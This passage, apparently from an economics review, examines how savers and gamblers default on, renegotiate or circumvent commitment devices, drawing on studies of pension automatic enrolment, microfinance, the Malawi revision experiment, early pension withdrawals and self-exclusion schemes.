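By the third date, the proportion accepting is close to the roughly 25% who join when they have to ask. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different plans and people who ask for escalation can drop out too. But it suggests that a default brings in many people who don't stay long.

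The third cause is that people change jobs. At the nine companies, between 43% and 90% of the workers left within five years. Someone who leaves before her first scheduled increase never gets one, and someone who has climbed from 3% to 6% may start again at 3% with her next employer. Leavers can also lose money their employer has paid in, because many plans let workers keep it only after a few years' service. In plans run by Vanguard, a large American investment company, 30% of departures happen before the worker has earned the right to keep the full employer contribution. Those who forfeit money lose 40% of their balance on average.

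Finally, workers took an average of 42% of their balances in cash when they left a job. Even those with between $10,000 and $20,000 took about 35%. Workers can withdraw money only in limited circumstances while they stay with an employer, but leaving removes that restriction. Anyone younger than 59½ who cashes out usually has to pay a 10% tax penalty as well as ordinary income tax, but this evidently doesn't stop many of them.

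Automatic enrolment increases cashing out by creating many small accounts. If a worker on $40,000 a year saves the 2% default for a year and then leaves, she has about $800 of her own contributions. At the time, an employer could close an account with less than $1,000 in it and send the worker a cheque without asking her, and nearly all the money in such accounts left the retirement system. Workers hired under the automatic policies cashed out a share of their savings about 9 percentage points higher than other workers did. People with balances of the same size behaved much the same whether or not they had been enrolled automatically, so most of the difference came from the size of the accounts.

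Choi and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which present bias explains both the higher saving and the later withdrawals. A worker who puts off opting out because it is a nuisance today will save more while she stays in her job. Once she leaves and can spend the money, the same bias leads her to take it out.

### How far other evidence disagrees

Acceptance of default escalation may have been unusually low in the 21 plans. Across all the plans Vanguard runs, 63% of workers were accepting it after one year and after two, and 60% after three. Choi and colleagues think workers in their sample may have been more aware of each approaching increase. They recalculated their results with Vanguard's acceptance rates and assumed, generously, that none of the additional accepters would otherwise have saved more. The effect of escalation rose from 0.2% of income to 0.9%, and the effect of both policies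 together from 0.8% to 1.1%. These gains are still well below the simple estimates. In OregonSaves, a state scheme for workers without a workplace plan, 47% of people who had previously left their settings alone accepted the first increase, which is closer to the lower acceptance in the 21 plans.

The evidence from Britain looks even more favourable, since the number of people opting out of workplace pensions did not increase significantly when the government raised the minimum contribution from 2% of income to 5% and then to 8%. But the default was also the lowest rate allowed, so workers had to accept the increase or leave the pension. Leaving also became more expensive, because the employer contribution they would lose rose from 1% of income to 3%. American workers can usually decline an increase and stay in the plan, keeping whatever their employer adds to their existing contributions.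 Britain's experience is therefore good evidence that people will tolerate rising contributions when refusing them is costly, but weaker evidence that they will do so when they can refuse at no cost.

The clearest evidence that defaults change behaviour comes from Afghanistan, where Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior*, randomly assigned employees to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as offering to add 50% to whatever they saved. From further experiments, they concluded that people stayed with the default mainly because of present bias and the mental effort of comparing savings plans.

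The Afghan study was a randomised trial, so differences between earlier and later hires can't explain the result. It is consistent with the American findings, which also show large early effects. *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reviews 13 field studies of automatic enrolment and gives the Afghan gain in contributions as 1.8% of income two months after the scheme began. Where researchers have followed people for longer, the gain has usually shrunk. At the first American company studied, automatic enrolment raised average contributions by 1.1% of income among people with 3 to 15 months' service, and by 0.5% at 26 months. In another study the gain fell from 0.6% to 0.3% over about three years. None of these figures accounts for money that people later cash out. Reuter, reviewing recent research on American workplace pensions, also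 concludes that the long-run effects are smaller than the short-run ones, and that debt finances some of the extra saving.

### Who stays with the default

An employer could skip escalation and enrol people at a high rate from the start, but this would work only if inertia were very strong. Beshears and colleagues studied a British company that did this, with a default of 12% of pay. The company contributed only by matching what employees saved above 12%, so the default was a poor choice for almost everybody. After a year, 25% of employees were still at the default rate, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. Yet 66% had left their money in the default investments, which suggests that employees had firmer views about how much they could afford to save than about where to invest it.

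Employees who stayed at the 12% default earned about a third less than the relationship between pay and saving among their colleagues would predict. The rate is unlikely to have suited them better. Low-paid employees who opted out moved further from 12% than well-paid ones did, which suggests that low-paid staff had more reason to leave. Beshears and colleagues conclude that low-paid staff found it harder to make an active decision, whether through procrastination or lack of financial expertise. A default that rises every year could therefore keep people enrolled longest when they can least afford the increases, although it could also help those who would otherwise reach retirement with nothing.

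Choukhmane's results support the second possibility. He finds that automatic enrolment raises average savings only modestly but makes them considerably more equal. His model explains people's behaviour with a cost of about $250 each time they change their contribution, which covers both the paperwork and the mental effort. Earlier researchers estimated this cost in the thousands of dollars because they assumed that a worker who failed to sign up lost years of tax relief and employer contributions. If she can make up most of the loss by saving more later, a much smaller cost is enough to explain the delay. Because $250 is a larger share of a low-paid worker's income, she is more likely to keep the default her employer sets.

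Being enrolled doesn't seem to teach people to save, either. Choukhmane looked at British workers who moved to a smaller employer that the automatic-enrolment law did not yet cover. Those whose previous employer had enrolled them were about 13 percentage points *less* likely to join the new pension than colleagues whose previous employer wasn't covered by the law. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point to 25, but it shows no sign of a lasting habit. The previously enrolled workers may have felt they had saved enough for the time being, or they may have got used to someone else doing it for them. Choi and colleagues note that the drop doesn't appear when the new employer also enrols people automatically.

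### What American law now requires

Congress expanded the use of these policies just as the evidence for them was weakening. Under the SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022, most 401(k) plans set up after 29 December 2022 must automatically enrol workers and raise their contributions unless they opt out. The requirement took effect for plan years beginning in 2025. Ten states have also passed laws requiring employers without a 401(k) plan to enrol their staff in individual retirement accounts.

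It is too early to know the long-run effect of the federal requirement. Increases are annual, so a worker enrolled in January 2025 would typically have faced only one by late 2026. In the 21 earlier plans, acceptance kept falling through the third increase. The main new result since the requirement took effect is Choukhmane's finding that the gains from automatic enrolment fade between the first year and the third. His data come from plans that adopted automatic enrolment before the law required it.

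Choi and colleagues think the American system is weakest when workers change jobs. They suggest making savings from previous jobs harder to withdraw, carrying a worker's contribution rate over to her next employer, or setting the rate by age so that she doesn't start again at a low one. In most other countries with individual pension accounts, workers have to contribute and can't normally withdraw the money before retirement unless the government releases it early. Save More Tomorrow, by contrast, appealed to workers partly because they could leave it, and a worker who leaves her job can usually take the money with her.

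## Renegotiating a commitment

Renegotiating a commitment means changing its terms with the consent of whoever enforces it. A penalty deters only people who expect to pay it, so renegotiation can defeat the purpose of a good contract if people expect the enforcer to waive the penalty. It can also release someone from a bad contract.

### The price of release

The saver in the earlier example, with β = 0.5, sees making the deposit as a loss of 1 on the day. Suppose she has signed a contract with a penalty of 2, which she would feel at once. She makes the deposit because the penalty is the larger loss. Now suppose the person who can release her from the contract will waive the penalty for 0.6. She pays, skips the deposit and ends up 0.6 worse off than if she had never signed. She would also pay and skip the deposit at any other price below 1.

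Raising the penalty, even to 40, doesn't help because she could avoid it by depositing, so in an ordinary week she would never pay more than 1 for a waiver. The strength of a commitment is the smaller of the penalty and the price of release, and here both have to be above 1 for the commitment to hold.

If the key-holder refuses to sell, she deposits and he collects nothing, so he gains from any price that makes up for the trouble of giving in, such as paperwork or embarrassment. If he would accept less than 1 for that trouble, some price will suit them both.

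In a week with a medical bill, making the deposit means giving up 20 units, so it looks worth −15 to her. If the penalty is high enough, a key-holder who can bargain could charge her nearly 15 to skip it, so he would earn most from the person with the best reason to ask. A fixed price of 5 would work much better. She would deposit in an ordinary week, and in a bad one she would pay 5 rather than make a deposit that leaves her 10 worse off. But this works only if the key-holder still insists on 5 when she offers 0.6.

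A sophisticated saver who expects before signing that she will buy a waiver for 0.6 looks for a stricter key-holder or turns the contract down. A fully naive saver sees no need for a contract, so she never asks about release.

A partially naive saver may ask about release before signing and still wrongly predict that she won't use it. If she believes her β will be 0.55, she expects the deposit to feel like −0.5 and is sure she would never pay 0.6 to escape it. She signs, but when the deposit is due, she pays to get out. The penalty of 2 was large enough, but she underestimated how much she would want to escape. Sophisticated savers should therefore be choosier about contracts, which fits John's finding that they sign up less often, choose higher penalties and default less.

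### Finding a strict key-holder

A friend is often a poor choice to enforce a savings commitment. He has to meet the saver to check on her progress, and she can ask for leniency each time.

*Breakable commitments* (Basu and Conning, 2016) considers a bank that can release a customer from her commitment. In the main example, a present-biased customer (β = 0.5) has 300 to spend over three periods. In the first period, she wants to spend 150 immediately and 75 in each later period. In the second, she would rather spend 100 and leave 50 for the third.

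The bank can profit from her change of mind. In the model, with these numbers, she would be as happy in the second period with about 94.5 immediately and 47.2 later as with two payments of 75. The new terms cost the bank 141.7 instead of 150, so it can gain up to 8.3 by replacing the contract. Its promise to be strict is credible only if breaking it would cost the bank at least that much.

If breaking the promise costs less, a sophisticated customer will accept only a weaker contract that nobody will later want to change. With a cost of 2, the most even lasting split of the remaining 150 is roughly 88 and 62. With no cost it is 100 and 50, the split she would have chosen without the bank. Basu and Conning (2021), in *Threats to Commitment*, describe such terms as partial concessions to future selves. She saves an amount that looks too small to an observer because saving more would lead to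 a costlier renegotiation later. Some people who would benefit from a strict contract get none, because the weak one a bank could credibly offer is worse for them than managing alone.

Naive customers don't insist on these safeguards. A bank without competitors can sell them a strict contract and then profit by relaxing it. In the model, such a bank may schedule as much of the customer's money as possible for the last period, since that leaves more to renegotiate.

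A bank can make its strictness believable by limiting what its owners can gain from giving in. If managers can enjoy only half of any profit, the 8.3 profit from giving in is worth about 4.2 to them, so a cost half as large is enough to deter them. Basu and Conning argue that this helps explain why non-profits, and companies partly controlled by them, are so common in microfinance (small-scale banking for poor people). Non-profit status attracts only sophisticated customers, because naive ones see no value in a promise not to renegotiate.

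A commitment contract also fails when customers can go to another lender. A rival loses nothing by undoing a contract it didn't write, so a customer who has bound herself at one bank can refinance at another. Basu and Conning link this to repayment crises in Morocco, Bosnia, Nicaragua and the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where microfinance had become more commercial and competitive. They don't test this interpretation, and rapid growth in lending could have caused the crises instead. They also note that American borrowers roll over or renew more than 80% of payday loans, but we can't tell from this how many borrowers had wanted a lender who would refuse to renew.

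In theory, a contract can also include a penalty that the saver won't later want to cancel. Suppose that if she makes an early withdrawal in the second period, the contract lets her withdraw her fourth-period savings in the third. In the second period she dislikes this, because she still gives the third and fourth periods equal weight. By the third she will be glad to take the money, so she has no reason to renegotiate. The penalty is therefore credible even if the key-holder is lenient, although few banks seem likely to sell such an account.

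### Businesses that profit when people change their minds

Some contracts set a price for changing one's mind, and the business hopes customers will pay it. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, show how this can happen even when lenders compete. The lenders offer cheap credit to anyone who repays quickly and charge a large penalty for falling behind. Borrowers who overestimate their self-control expect to repay quickly, so the loan looks like a bargain. Then they put off repaying, and their penalties pay for the cheap credit.

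Borrowers who slightly overestimate their self-control can pay a lot for it, because the contract imposes a large penalty for delaying even a small repayment. Heidhues and Kőszegi point to credit cards that charged no interest if the customer paid the whole bill, but charged it on every purchase if she left even $1 unpaid. In their model, banning large penalties for small delays makes these slightly naive borrowers better off. American regulators and Congress introduced restrictions of this kind in 2008 and 2009. Borrowers who *underestimate* their self-control lose nothing in the model.

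A commitment contract and an exploitative loan can look similar because both charge people for departing from a plan. It matters who receives the penalty and whether the recipient would prefer the customer to succeed. The bank in John's study gave its termination fees to charity, so the fees gave it no reason to want customers to fail.

People may learn to avoid these contracts if the losses are large enough. Balzer and Young (2026), in *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*, model customers who can spend time, effort or money on understanding how they are likely to behave. Customers do this when the harm from staying naive exceeds what they would spend to find out. A monopolist that takes more from each naive customer will therefore have fewer of them, which gives it a reason to take less.

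This restraint can make well-meant policies backfire. If customers expect help understanding their own behaviour, they have less reason to work it out themselves, and the monopolist may more severely exploit those who remain naive. Competition can also make exploitation worse, because a firm that holds back loses naive customers to rivals with more tempting offers. These are possibilities in a theoretical model, and Balzer and Young don't estimate how often they occur.

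Some evidence suggests that people's awareness of their own behavior varies with experience and cost. Allcott and colleagues found that among payday borrowers, only the least experienced quarter underestimated their future borrowing. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney found that people keep paying for subscriptions they no longer value, and argued that the charges are too small to be worth monitoring. If the same is true of commitments, people may learn more slowly from a series of cheap waivers than from one painful penalty.

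### Reopening choices in Malawi

In *Revising Commitments*, Giné, Goldberg and colleagues offered farmers in central Malawi the chance to change the terms of their commitments, to see how many would accept. A trial that holds people to their original terms can't measure this.

In January and February 2010, interviewers questioned 1,071 married couples from the tobacco-growing households in the savings trial by Brune and colleagues. Husbands and wives separately decided how to divide 2,000 kwacha (about $13, or roughly a month's wages) between an earlier and a later payment, by placing 20 beans worth 100 kwacha each in two dishes. Money left for the later payment grew by 10% to 100%, depending on the question. In five questions, the earlier payment came the next day and the later one 30 days after that. In another five, both dates were 60 days further away.

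The researchers then rolled dice to select one choice by one member of each couple, and gave that person vouchers for the two payments. They said that nobody could change the dates. The dice selected one of the more distant choices in about two-thirds of cases. Without warning, the researchers tried to revisit 722 of these people 2 to 16 days before the first payment, and reached 661. They laid out each person's original division in beans and asked the person to divide the money again at the same rate of return.

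Of the 661 people revisited, 432 (65%) changed their division. Of those, 52% moved money to the earlier date and 48% to the later one. Many changes were large, with 64% of revisers moving at least 400 kwacha. About a quarter of those who moved money to the earlier date shifted at least half of the total, compared with about 15% of those who moved it to the later date. Across everyone revisited, the earlier payment rose by an average of only 61 kwacha.

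If present bias causes people to abandon their plans, two patterns should appear. People whose first answers suggested present bias should move more money forward, and everyone with that bias should do so more as the payment gets close. Giné and colleagues found both:

| Difference | Extra money moved to the earlier date |
|---|---|
| More present bias in the first interview (one standard deviation) | 60 kwacha |
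| Second visit at most six days before the first payment | 125 kwacha |
| Return on waiting lower by 50 percentage points | 111 kwacha |

The timing result is the stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned the date of the second visit. People visited later had up to two more weeks for something to go wrong, but so few reported serious shocks that this seems unlikely to explain the difference.

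The link with measured present bias is harder to interpret. It did not appear among the third of people who responded more strongly to the interest rate when the payments were far in the future. Their first answers may have reflected foreseeable changes in how much they would need the money, such as food shortages before the harvest.

A spouse's wishes made little difference to people's revisions. When one spouse had wanted 100 kwacha more paid early than the other, the other's revision moved only about 4 kwacha in that direction, an estimate precise enough to rule out a large effect. People with many relatives in the village did not move noticeably more money forward either.

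The evidence on emergencies is much weaker. Only about 2% of the people revisited had lost a family member since the first interview. The experiment also ran in the lean season, when most households expected almost no income and so had little income to lose. The estimated effect of a death was 56 kwacha, with a margin of error of about 400. Household shocks explained few revisions in this trial, but they could matter a great deal at other times of year.

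*Backing out of Commitment Devices in Malawi*, a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, which helped run the experiment, concludes that many revisions are due to time-inconsistent preferences. This conclusion is too strong, because everything the researchers measured accounted for only about 5% of the variation in revisions, and nearly half of those who revised had become *more* patient.

Some changes were probably noise. In the first interview, people gave identical answers to the near and distant versions of a question only 27% of the time. In 19% of comparisons, they failed to leave more for later when the return on waiting rose. Some people may also have thought that a researcher who came back with more beans expected a change, although the researchers showed them the original division partly to counter this.

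The farmers didn't have to ask for the change, pay for it or give a reason, so the share who would ask a bank to release them is probably well below 65%. Giné and colleagues conclude that commitment could help some people substantially, but only a minority showed present bias that foreseeable changes in need could not easily explain. The others could end up with restrictions they don't need.

### Governments that unlocked pensions

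Compulsory pensions aren't commitment devices, because workers don't choose them. But governments can let workers withdraw the money early, and in 2020 the pandemic put governments under pressure to do so.

Australians normally can't withdraw their pension savings until about age 60. From April 2020, the government let people who had lost their jobs or much of their income withdraw up to A$10,000, and a further A$10,000 from July. Applicants declared online that they qualified and didn't have to send proof first. By the time the scheme closed at the end of the year, around three million people had withdrawn about A$36 billion. Many of them were younger workers with small balances.

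Between July 2020 and April 2021, Chile's Congress passed three laws, two of them constitutional amendments, that each let pension savers withdraw 10% of their balance. Savers did not have to show hardship, and those with small balances could withdraw everything. More than ten million people used the first withdrawal, and the three withdrawals totaled about US$50 billion. The government opposed the first withdrawal but sponsored its own version of the second. Having released the money once, the government found the next request harder to refuse, although Congress rejected a fourth withdrawal in late 2021.

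Spending patterns don't show whether people needed the pension money they withdrew. In Australia, bank records showed a sharp rise in spending soon after the payments, including on gambling, while people in official surveys mostly reported paying bills, housing costs and debts, or saving the money. In Chile, purchases of durable goods jumped, but much of the money stayed in bank accounts. People who move the money to a current account may be keeping it in case they lose their jobs, while people who pay rent with it may have spent their wages on something else.

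The Chilean figures are especially hard to interpret because nearly everyone could withdraw. Many people also distrusted the pension system, so they may have withdrawn because they thought their money was safer elsewhere. The Australian hardship rules should have selected people with greater need, but applicants certified their own eligibility, so the number of withdrawals doesn't show how many met the rules.

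Stricter government limits on early pension withdrawals may not serve everyone better, even without emergencies. *On the Commitment Needs of Partially Naive Agents* (Liu, Andersen and Bhattacharya, 2020) analyses such limits in a model with no shocks to income or spending needs. In this model, sophisticated people are happier with tighter limits, but partially naive people may not be.

### Justified revisions and lapses

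When the deposit is due, the saver wants to skip it both in an ordinary week and in the week of the medical bill. If asked about both weeks a month earlier, she would have wanted to deposit in the ordinary week and skip the week of the bill. A revision is justified if she would have agreed to it beforehand, knowing the circumstances, and is a lapse if it appeals to her only because the sacrifice is now immediate.

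A key-holder usually can't see whether someone asking for early release is having a lapse, and he can't always tell from a record of what she did. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, model borrowers whose patience varies from one period to the next but who never disagree with their earlier plans. When such a borrower is impatient, she takes money early on worse terms, as she had planned. Her contract resembles those that Heidhues and Kőszegi attribute to naive present bias. If she also judged correctly how often she would be impatient, a regulator working under the same constraints as the lenders could not make her better off. So a penalty for taking money early is not, on its own, evidence of a lapse.

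Asking savers beforehand how often they will need release can reveal overconfidence in a group. If they predict one time in ten and then request release six times in ten, most of them have misjudged something. The comparison can't identify which requests were lapses, and it misses sophisticated savers, who may predict their own lapses correctly.

Another approach is to make people request a waiver a week ahead. At that point the deposit still looks worth +2 to the saver, so she has no reason to ask unless she expects a bad week. The Malawian results are consistent with this, since people moved less money forward when the payment was more than six days off, but nobody in that experiment had to request a change in advance. A saver with a sick child can't wait a week, so she would still need an exception like the one SEED made for anyone with a hospital bill.

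## Getting around a commitment without breaking it

People can also circumvent a commitment by keeping its terms while undoing what it was meant to achieve. The record then shows that they did what they promised. Unlike defaulting, circumvention carries no penalty, and unlike renegotiating, it needs nobody's consent.

The saver in the earlier example, with β = 0.5, gives up 6 units of well-being on the day of the deposit to gain 10 later. Suppose her contract has a penalty of 2 for skipping the deposit, but she can also take out a loan that restores her spending that day and reduces her later well-being by 11. (She wouldn't borrow if she hadn't made the deposit, because spending beyond her usual amount is worth much less to her.) Depositing feels like −1, skipping feels like −2, and depositing and borrowing feels like 0.5 × (10 − 11) = −0.5, so she deposits and borrows. In the long run she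 ends up 1 unit worse off than if she had never signed. Raising the penalty to 40 would make no difference, because she avoids it by making the deposit. She will borrow as long as the loan reduces her later well-being by less than 12.

Follow-through figures count this saver as a success. Researchers can detect the problem only if they also see her other accounts.

### Borrowing more or drawing down other savings

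Some of the best evidence comes from British workplace pensions, where employers enrolled workers by default. These workers' saving rose without much of a decision on their part, so people who choose to bind themselves may behave differently.

Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?*, studied about 160,000 employers with 2 to 29 staff. The government had assigned these firms different start dates for automatic enrolment, between June 2015 and April 2017, based on the last two digits of a payroll tax number. Because the digits are effectively random, the researchers could use pension records linked to credit files to compare people enrolled earlier with people enrolled later.

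According to the revised estimates, the average worker had an extra £33 to £39 in her pension and an extra £7 of unsecured debt, such as personal loans and overdrafts, for each month since enrolment. The debt offset about a fifth of the new pension saving, but about half of what workers themselves paid in, because more than half of the saving came from employers and tax relief.

The extra debt doesn't seem to have caused financial distress. After 41 months, the share of workers with a loan default in the previous six years had fallen by 1.6 percentage points, and credit scores had risen slightly. Workers were also 1.9 points more likely to have a mortgage, from a base of 38%. The mortgages added far more debt than the personal loans did, but mortgage debt usually pays for a house, so it needn't make anybody poorer.

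Beshears and colleagues can't tell why people borrowed. Some may have sensibly spent part of their employer's contribution in advance, and others may have had expenses from a new home. Some may have kept spending as before without noticing that their pay had fallen. None of them was necessarily trying to get around the pension, but the effect on their savings is the same as if they had been.

In *The Effect of Increasing Retirement Saving on Consumption, Balance Sheets, and Welfare*, Choukhmane and Palmer (2025) used records from a large British bank to study how people's spending changed when the minimum pension contribution rose in April 2018 and April 2019. They compared workers whose contributions had to rise with workers already paying in more than the new minimum. For every £1 of lost take-home pay, workers cut their spending by 34p, mostly on things like restaurants and leisure.

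When the data end, 19 months after the first increase, the average affected worker had an extra £1,247 in her pension, £816 of which had come out of her pay. The table shows how she made up for the £816.

| Source | Share of the lost pay |
|---|---|
| Lower spending | about 40% |
| Lower current-account balance | 19% |
| More credit-card debt | 11% |
| More debt on other loans | 21% |
| Unexplained | 10% |

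(The paper's text attributes the 19% to credit cards, but its account balance estimates show that it belongs to current accounts.) Workers therefore offset £416, which is about half of their own sacrifice and a third of the whole £1,247. Their total savings still rose by roughly £750 to £830, depending on where the unexplained money came from.

Workers' responses varied widely around the average. The third with the least money in the bank cut their spending the most, while the third with the most showed no clear cut. A worker with savings can use them to cover a higher pension contribution until they run out, but a worker without savings has to spend less or borrow.

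Borrowing to cover a pension contribution can be sensible for a few months, because the worker collects her employer's contribution. If she carries the card debt for years, the interest exceeds what the employer paid in. From the persistence of this pattern over six years, Choukhmane and Palmer estimate that 55% of workers are present-biased, with an average β of about 0.55. They assume these workers are naive and keep expecting to clear the debt soon, and so can undo a commitment for years without planning to.

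### Where researchers found little offsetting

The US Army began automatically enrolling new civilian staff in a pension plan in August 2010, at 3% of pay. *Borrowing to Save?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2020) compared 26,802 people hired in the year after the change with 32,072 hired in the year before. Four years after hiring, the policy had raised total contributions by 4.1% of a year's salary. Debt other than car loans and first mortgages was 0.6% of salary lower, and credit scores had not changed. The published version (2022) reports one possible sign of financial distress, an increase in first-mortgage balances in foreclosure.

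The estimate for debt is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of 2.4% of salary to a rise of 1.2%. The upper end is more than a quarter of the extra contributions, so the Army data are consistent with an offset as large as the British one. The estimates for car loans and mortgages are positive but uncertain. The study also had no data on bank balances, although federal employees seem to have had little to draw on. In another sample, with higher average pay, the typical federal employee had enough in the bank the day before payday to cover five days of spending.

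Chetty and colleagues found that Danish households undid about 20% to 30% of the increase from compulsory saving by taking on debt and saving less elsewhere. An American study by Derby, Mackie and Mortenson, cited by Choi and colleagues, found no sign that couples offset one partner's pension saving by reducing the other's. After a year, clients of SEED, the locked account in the Philippines, had neither borrowed more nor run down their other savings.

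So in most of these cases people kept more than half of the extra saving, at least while the money was in the account. (American workers who cash out their pensions when they change jobs undo it later.)

### Credit that opens a lock

A commitment device can also stop working when someone invents a new way around it. A house, for example, helps its owner save because selling it is slow and expensive, and the mortgage makes her pay off a little of the loan every month. If she can borrow against the house at short notice, she can make every mortgage payment on time and still spend what she has saved.

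Laibson predicted this problem in his 1997 paper. In his model, people can restrain their spending by holding wealth in an asset that takes one period to sell or borrow against. When a saver wants to spend, the money would arrive too late, and a period earlier she doesn't yet want to spend it. The "golden eggs" in the paper's title refer to the fable's goose, which, like this asset, pays well over time but loses its value if the owner tries to get everything at once. Once people can borrow against the asset instantly, it no longer restrains their spending in the model.

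By the time he wrote, American credit had been moving in that direction for years. The share of families with a credit card accepted at many different shops rose from 16% in 1970 to 54% in 1989. Home equity lines of credit, which let owners borrow against the house whenever they like, were almost unheard of before the mid-1980s, but 8.3% of homeowners had one by 1993–94.

With β = 0.6, the model implies that instant credit eventually reduces the country's capital from 3 times annual output to 2.7. Consumers would need a one-off payment worth 9% of annual output to accept the change. At β = 0.8 the payment falls to 1.6%, and with no present bias it is zero. The US personal saving rate did fall, from an average of 7.3% of disposable income from 1946 to 1984 to 5.3% over the next ten years. But many other things changed in those years, and Laibson presents instant credit as a possible explanation.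 His model also has no emergencies, so it leaves out the main benefit of borrowing.

Kovacs and Moran (2022), in *Financial Innovation, the Decline in Household Savings...*, fitted a model of household behaviour to data on how spending grows over time, then simulated easier access to home equity. The loss from weaker commitment was about 1.7 times the gain from being able to smooth spending through good and bad times. The personal saving rate fell by 2.5 percentage points, half because of weaker commitment and half because people who can borrow in an emergency have less need to save for one. A drop in saving after people gain easier access to their wealth is therefore poor evidence, by itself, of how much that access harmed them.

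These figures depend on the model. A more direct test comes from Texas, which severely restricted borrowing against a home for general spending until the law changed in 1997. Abdallah (2011) compared Texas with other places before and after the change and found a sizeable increase in household spending. This shows that the old restriction held spending down, but not that homeowners regretted the extra spending. The new law may also have raised house values, a possibility that *Does Collateral Value Affect Asset Prices?* (2021) investigates, and owners may have spent more because they felt richer.

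The long-run evidence on home equity withdrawal is also mixed. Bartscher, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *The distribution of household debt in the United States, 1950-2022*, attribute almost half of the growth in American household debt after 1980 to it. Households born between 1945 and 1954 approached retirement owing almost 120% of their annual income on average, compared with 30% to 60% for the pre-war generations. Yet their net worth did not fall behind, because house prices rose as they borrowed. Many were spending gains from rising house prices rather than savings built up through mortgage payments, though the borrowing left them more exposed to a fall in income or a rise in interest rates. Sheng Guo, an economist at Florida International University, found that homeowners who withdrew equity spent more at the time, but those who did so during the housing boom later spent less and had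 less wealth.

Not everyone who is offered a way out of a commitment takes it. Finnish households were given a free option to stop repaying the principal on their mortgages for up to a year, and *Limited demand for flexibility* (Vihriälä, 2019) reports that only one in five applied. Some of the rest may have wanted to keep the discipline of regular payments. Others may have missed the offer or put off applying, and so kept saving through their repayments.

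### Gambling where the rule doesn't apply

Gamblers who self-exclude ask operators to refuse their bets for a set period. In Britain, the national scheme, GAMSTOP, covers all online gambling companies with a British licence. More than half a million people had registered by 2025. They choose a minimum period of between six months and five years and can't end it early. But the scheme doesn't cover betting shops, which have their own, or foreign websites without a British licence. Some of these websites advertise that they are "not on GAMSTOP", so members can use the scheme's name to find somewhere to bet.

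How often self-exclusion fails depends on whether gambling elsewhere counts as failure. Ladouceur and colleagues (2000), in *Analysis of a Casino's Self-Exclusion Program*, surveyed gamblers who were excluding themselves from a casino in Quebec. Among those who had done so before, 36% had broken the agreement by going back to the casino during the exclusion. Half had gambled on something else, such as video poker machines outside the casino, which the agreement didn't forbid. About two-thirds had therefore kept the agreement, but only 30% said they had stopped gambling altogether, which is presumably what most of them had wanted.

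A national scheme closes some of these gaps. Sweden has had one, Spelpaus, since 2019, and all licensed operators must check it. In a survey of Swedish online gamblers by Håkansson and Widinghoff, *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (2020), 38% of those who had excluded themselves said they had gambled anyway. The figure probably overstates the failure rate, because a survey of online gamblers will miss many of those who stopped. It also counts a single lapse the same as a return to daily betting.

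Other counts can mislead in the opposite direction. Licensed companies can record the excluded customers they turn away, but they can't see those who go straight to an unlicensed site. If more people did that, recorded attempts might fall and the scheme would appear to be working better. Surveys of people who use unlicensed sites measure the share of users who have excluded themselves, which can be much smaller than the share of excluded gamblers who use the sites. Suppose 30 out of 100 excluded gamblers bet on such sites, along with 970 people who never excluded themselves. Then 30% of the excluded gamblers have got round the scheme, but they make up only 3% of the sites' customers.

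None of these counts measures how much the scheme helped. Someone who used to lose £500 a month and now loses £50 offshore has got around his exclusion but may still be much better off. But unlicensed sites can be worse for him than licensed ones, since they don't have to offer the protections a licence requires. To find the net effect, researchers would need to track how much people gamble in total, including with operators that have no reason to share their records.

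### When the checking is weak

People can also exploit the way a commitment is checked. The nicotine test in CARES, the Philippine smoking contract, detects smoking only from roughly the last few days. A smoker who knows the test date can stop briefly, pass, collect her savings and start again. The later surprise test was therefore better evidence of quitting. Gym contracts have a similar weakness if they rely on entry records, which also count a member who swipes her card and leaves without exercising.

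Many commitment contracts rely on honest reporting. StickK lets users appoint a referee or report on themselves. A person who falsely reports success has broken the commitment and hidden it, which isn't strictly circumvention, but the record looks the same as if she had succeeded.

In the deposit example, the saver needs a penalty above 1 to make the deposit. If the penalty is 2 but her referee reports only 40% of failures, she expects to lose 0.8 by skipping the deposit, so she skips it. A penalty of 4 would be enough if he kept reporting at the same rate, but a friend may be less willing to report her as the penalty grows. (A referee who openly lets her off is waiving the penalty, which is renegotiation.) If she reports on herself, only her dislike of lying stops her from hiding a failure, and a larger penalty makes lying more tempting.

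As with key-holders, a partially naive saver may choose a lenient referee because she doesn't expect to fail. The Indian data-entry workers couldn't choose a friend to vouch for their output, because it was recorded at work.

Weak enforcement doesn't always make a commitment useless. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some of them got an app that let them set daily time limits for other apps, with any change taking effect the next day. When they reached a limit, most could postpone it, some immediately and others after a wait of up to 20 minutes. Postponing was free, and setting limits was optional.

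Average use of social media, web browsers and YouTube on the phone still fell by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. The limits presumably worked because they interrupted people. Someone who picks up her phone without thinking has to decide whether to carry on, and if she has to wait, the reward is no longer immediate. In the β–δ model, even a short delay can remove the effect of present bias, as in Laibson's model of the illiquid asset. The phone's records don't include time people moved to a laptop, so they may overstate the fall in total screen time.

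### What makes circumvention likely

How widely a rule applies matters most when the activity it leaves out is almost the same as the one it covers. Beshears and colleagues describe an experiment in which Guttman-Kenney and colleagues made it harder for credit-card customers to find the option of automatically paying only the minimum each month. Customers signed up for larger automatic payments, then made smaller manual ones, and their debt didn't change. Both kinds of payment come from the same bank account and reduce the same debt, so the changes roughly cancelled out. In another study by Medina, reminders to pay a credit-card bill reduced late fees but increased overdraft fees.

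Pension saving is harder to offset. A worker has to take out a loan or draw on savings she may not have, and the British results suggest that people with money in the bank can do this most easily. An unlicensed betting site is a much closer substitute for a licensed one, and opening an account there takes only a few minutes. Inertia stops people from looking for a way round a commitment, as it may have done in Finland, but it also keeps their spending at its old level after their pay has fallen, so they build up debt without deciding to borrow.

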